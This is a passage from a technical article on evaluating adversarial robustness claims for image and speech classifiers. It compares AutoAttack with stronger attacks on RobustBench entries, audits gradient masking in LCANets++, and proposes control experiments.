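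*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that a network can pass four checks while its PGD accuracy still overstates its robustness. Accuracy fell from 76.81% against one PGD step to 44.83% against 40. Examples made on another network were weaker than the 40-step attack, leaving accuracy at 70.13%. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 lowered accuracy to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%, and testing 100,000 random points per image found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. But AutoAttack lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 39.43%, more than five points below the PGD figure.

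Checking the signs by eye is also slow, so *Indicators of Attack Failure* proposes six indicators that software can compute while the attack runs, with a fix to try for each failure.

### Why AutoAttack is a minimum

AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the network it tests, so it can miss adversarial examples that a tailored attack would find. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack but replaces that accuracy when someone finds a stronger attack. Several of its CIFAR-10 entries add a special layer to a network that is also on the list, so the two can be compared directly. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and the last column gives the lowest known accuracy of the network without the layer.

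| CIFAR-10 network (year published) | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsifying layer on a WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| Sparsifying layer on a RaWideResNet-70-16 (2024) | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block on a WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all DenseNet-121 (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

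In the first three rows, the layer appears to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears under a better attack. MeanSparse, the sparsifying layer, centers each feature on its average before making the features sparse. It lost its advantage when the attack used a smooth substitute for the layer on the backward pass. The neural ODE block lets its activity evolve toward a stable equilibrium, much as an LCA layer does. Adding adversarial examples made on the underlying network lowered its accuracy by seven points. For k-winners-take-all, the lower accuracy figure required 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack.

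The 0.6-point deficit in the first row shows that the apparent gain of 1.6 points was not real, but it is too small to conclude that the layer did harm.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. They ran a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, and kept the smallest one found for each image. This gives robust accuracy at every budget, which matters because the ranking of networks depends on the budget. When they varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defenses moved at least five places in the ranking. Ensembles of a few attacks from the pool matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defenses held out for testing.

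Scionis and colleagues call the pool's combined result the "attack frontier", and it is only as reliable as the attacks in the pool. If every attack follows a misleading gradient, the frontier overestimates robustness, and so does an ensemble that matches it perfectly. For a layer with jumps or loops, the pool needs at least one attack built for that layer.

A proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy to go with the upper bound from an attack. One network on RobustBench has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a certified robust accuracy of 32.24%, so AutoAttack overestimated its true robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Nobody could have known that from AutoAttack alone. The network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

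### An audit of LCANets++

Dibbo and colleagues extended the LCA front end to several layers in 2023 and reported that the resulting network resisted white-box attacks. In their main network, which distinguishes the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop", LCA layers replace both convolutional layers, with batch normalization between them. The attacks change the network's input features, MFCCs, a compact description of a sound's spectrum over time. An l-infinity budget on these features can't be compared with a budget on pixels.

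| Network | Attack | No attack | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FGSM | 86.6% | 43.9% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary | PGD | 86.6% | 38.2% | 14.7% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| One LCA layer | FGSM | 93.9% | 26.1% | 12.3% | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| One LCA layer | PGD | 93.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two LCA layers | FGSM | 95.0% | 67.9% | 41.8% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| Two LCA layers | PGD | 95.0% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

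Under PGD, the network with two LCA layers loses 36 points of accuracy at a budget of 0.01 and only two more at 0.03. Taken at face value, these results mean that about a third of the recordings lie within 0.01 of a decision boundary and hardly any lie between 0.01 and 0.03 from one. That distribution would be odd but possible.

At 0.03, single-step FGSM leaves 41.4% accuracy and PGD leaves 56.7%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the recordings and its figure is certainly too high. FGSM accuracy also levels off at about 41% from 0.016 onward, which could happen if the gradients for the remaining recordings are zero or useless.

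Poor attack settings may be part of the cause. Dibbo and colleagues don't give the number of PGD steps, the step size or the number of restarts, and FGSM also slightly beats PGD on the ordinary network at 0.03. But a larger budget did make PGD stronger against the ordinary network, whose accuracy fell from 38.2% to 2.5%. Something about the network with two LCA layers prevents the attack from benefiting from the extra budget.

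The result for the network with one LCA layer makes masking even more likely. At 0.01 that network keeps 2.8% accuracy under PGD, against 38.2% for the ordinary network, so competition in the first layer made it much easier to attack. If the robustness in the table were real, a second such layer would have to undo that loss and add another 20 points. The simpler explanation is that the gradient gets through one recurrent layer but not through two with a normalization step between them. The table can't prove this, because the two networks also differ in their learned features.

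The black-box test by Dibbo and colleagues doesn't show whether the layer protects the network, because the attack was weak even against an undefended network. They trained a substitute network on the target's outputs and used it to make adversarial examples. At a budget of 0.03, these examples left the two-layer network with 92.8% accuracy, and Gaussian noise at the same setting left it with 92.7%. The ordinary, undefended network kept 86.4% accuracy against the black-box attack, whereas FGSM reduced it to 1.7%.

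A decision-based attack on the two-layer network itself, run within the same budgets until more queries stop helping, would settle the question. If accuracy at 0.03 falls far below 41%, the gradient was masked. If it stays near 41% and then drops steadily to zero at larger budgets, the second layer protects the network. The evaluator could start the search from the successful FGSM examples and report the share of recordings whose gradient is exactly zero. Standard AutoAttack needs a small change before it can run on this network, because its targeted loss uses the fourth-largest logit and the network has only three logits.

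Dibbo and colleagues describe the slow decline as robustness. Their paper doesn't discuss the plateau or the fact that FGSM beat PGD.

### Controls that isolate the mechanism

Suppose the strongest attacks still find a gain. Four comparisons can show whether the mechanism produced it.

**Equal clean accuracy.** The two-layer LCA network's clean accuracy is 8.4 points higher than the ordinary network's, so part of any lead under attack exists before the attack. Dibbo and colleagues suggest that the short training on few recordings caused this gap. A longer training run would test this. When the layer lowers clean accuracy instead, the fair comparison is with an ordinary network that lost the same amount in another way, for instance through adversarial training with a small perturbation budget.

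The network with the layer has to be compared with the same network retrained without it, since later layers adapt to whatever precedes them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds a useful variant, in which every part meant to provide protection is removed and what is left is attacked. If that network still looks robust, the attack is failing for some unrelated reason. Removing parts one at a time is better still. For example, the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network turned out to be weaker than an ordinary one once its threshold was removed.

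The control proposed for LCANets is an equally sparse layer without competition. It uses the same dictionary, with the threshold raised until the number of active units matches. The numbers should match on attacked images as well as clean ones, because an attack can switch on more units in one layer than in the other.

A low-pass filter is a useful comparison because many of these layers smooth the image as a side effect, and a simple blur performed nearly as well as several of them on noisy or altered images. To match the blur to the layer, the evaluator feeds the layer striped patterns of increasing fineness, records how much of each one survives, and picks the blur that removes fine stripes to the same degree. The evaluator then retrains the classifier behind the blur. A blur is linear and its gradient is easy to compute, so its robust accuracy is less likely to be inflated than the layer's.

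All of these networks should face the same attacks, including the tailored ones, and each should be trained from several random starting points. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of half a percentage point. Differences between training runs add to this error, so a one-point gain from a single run is weak evidence that the layer helps.

### The level to beat on CIFAR-10

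As of April 2026, the best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has 73.71% accuracy under attack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and 93.68% on clean images. This very large residual network from 2024 was adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. At the same budget, Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% accuracy and a network with ordinary training has 0.0%. Every network in the top ten was trained with at least 20 million synthetic images, so most of the progress since 2017 has come from adversarial training with more data and larger networks.

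The k-winners-take-all network ranks 94th of the 99 entries. The front end that passes on signs instead of values kept 37.33% accuracy under its designers' own attack, which would put it in the bottom fifteen, though it was trained without adversarial images. The random-winner network from 2021 is not on the list. The lowest accuracy its designers report, 79.00%, would put it first by more than five points, so it would be worth having another group attack it.
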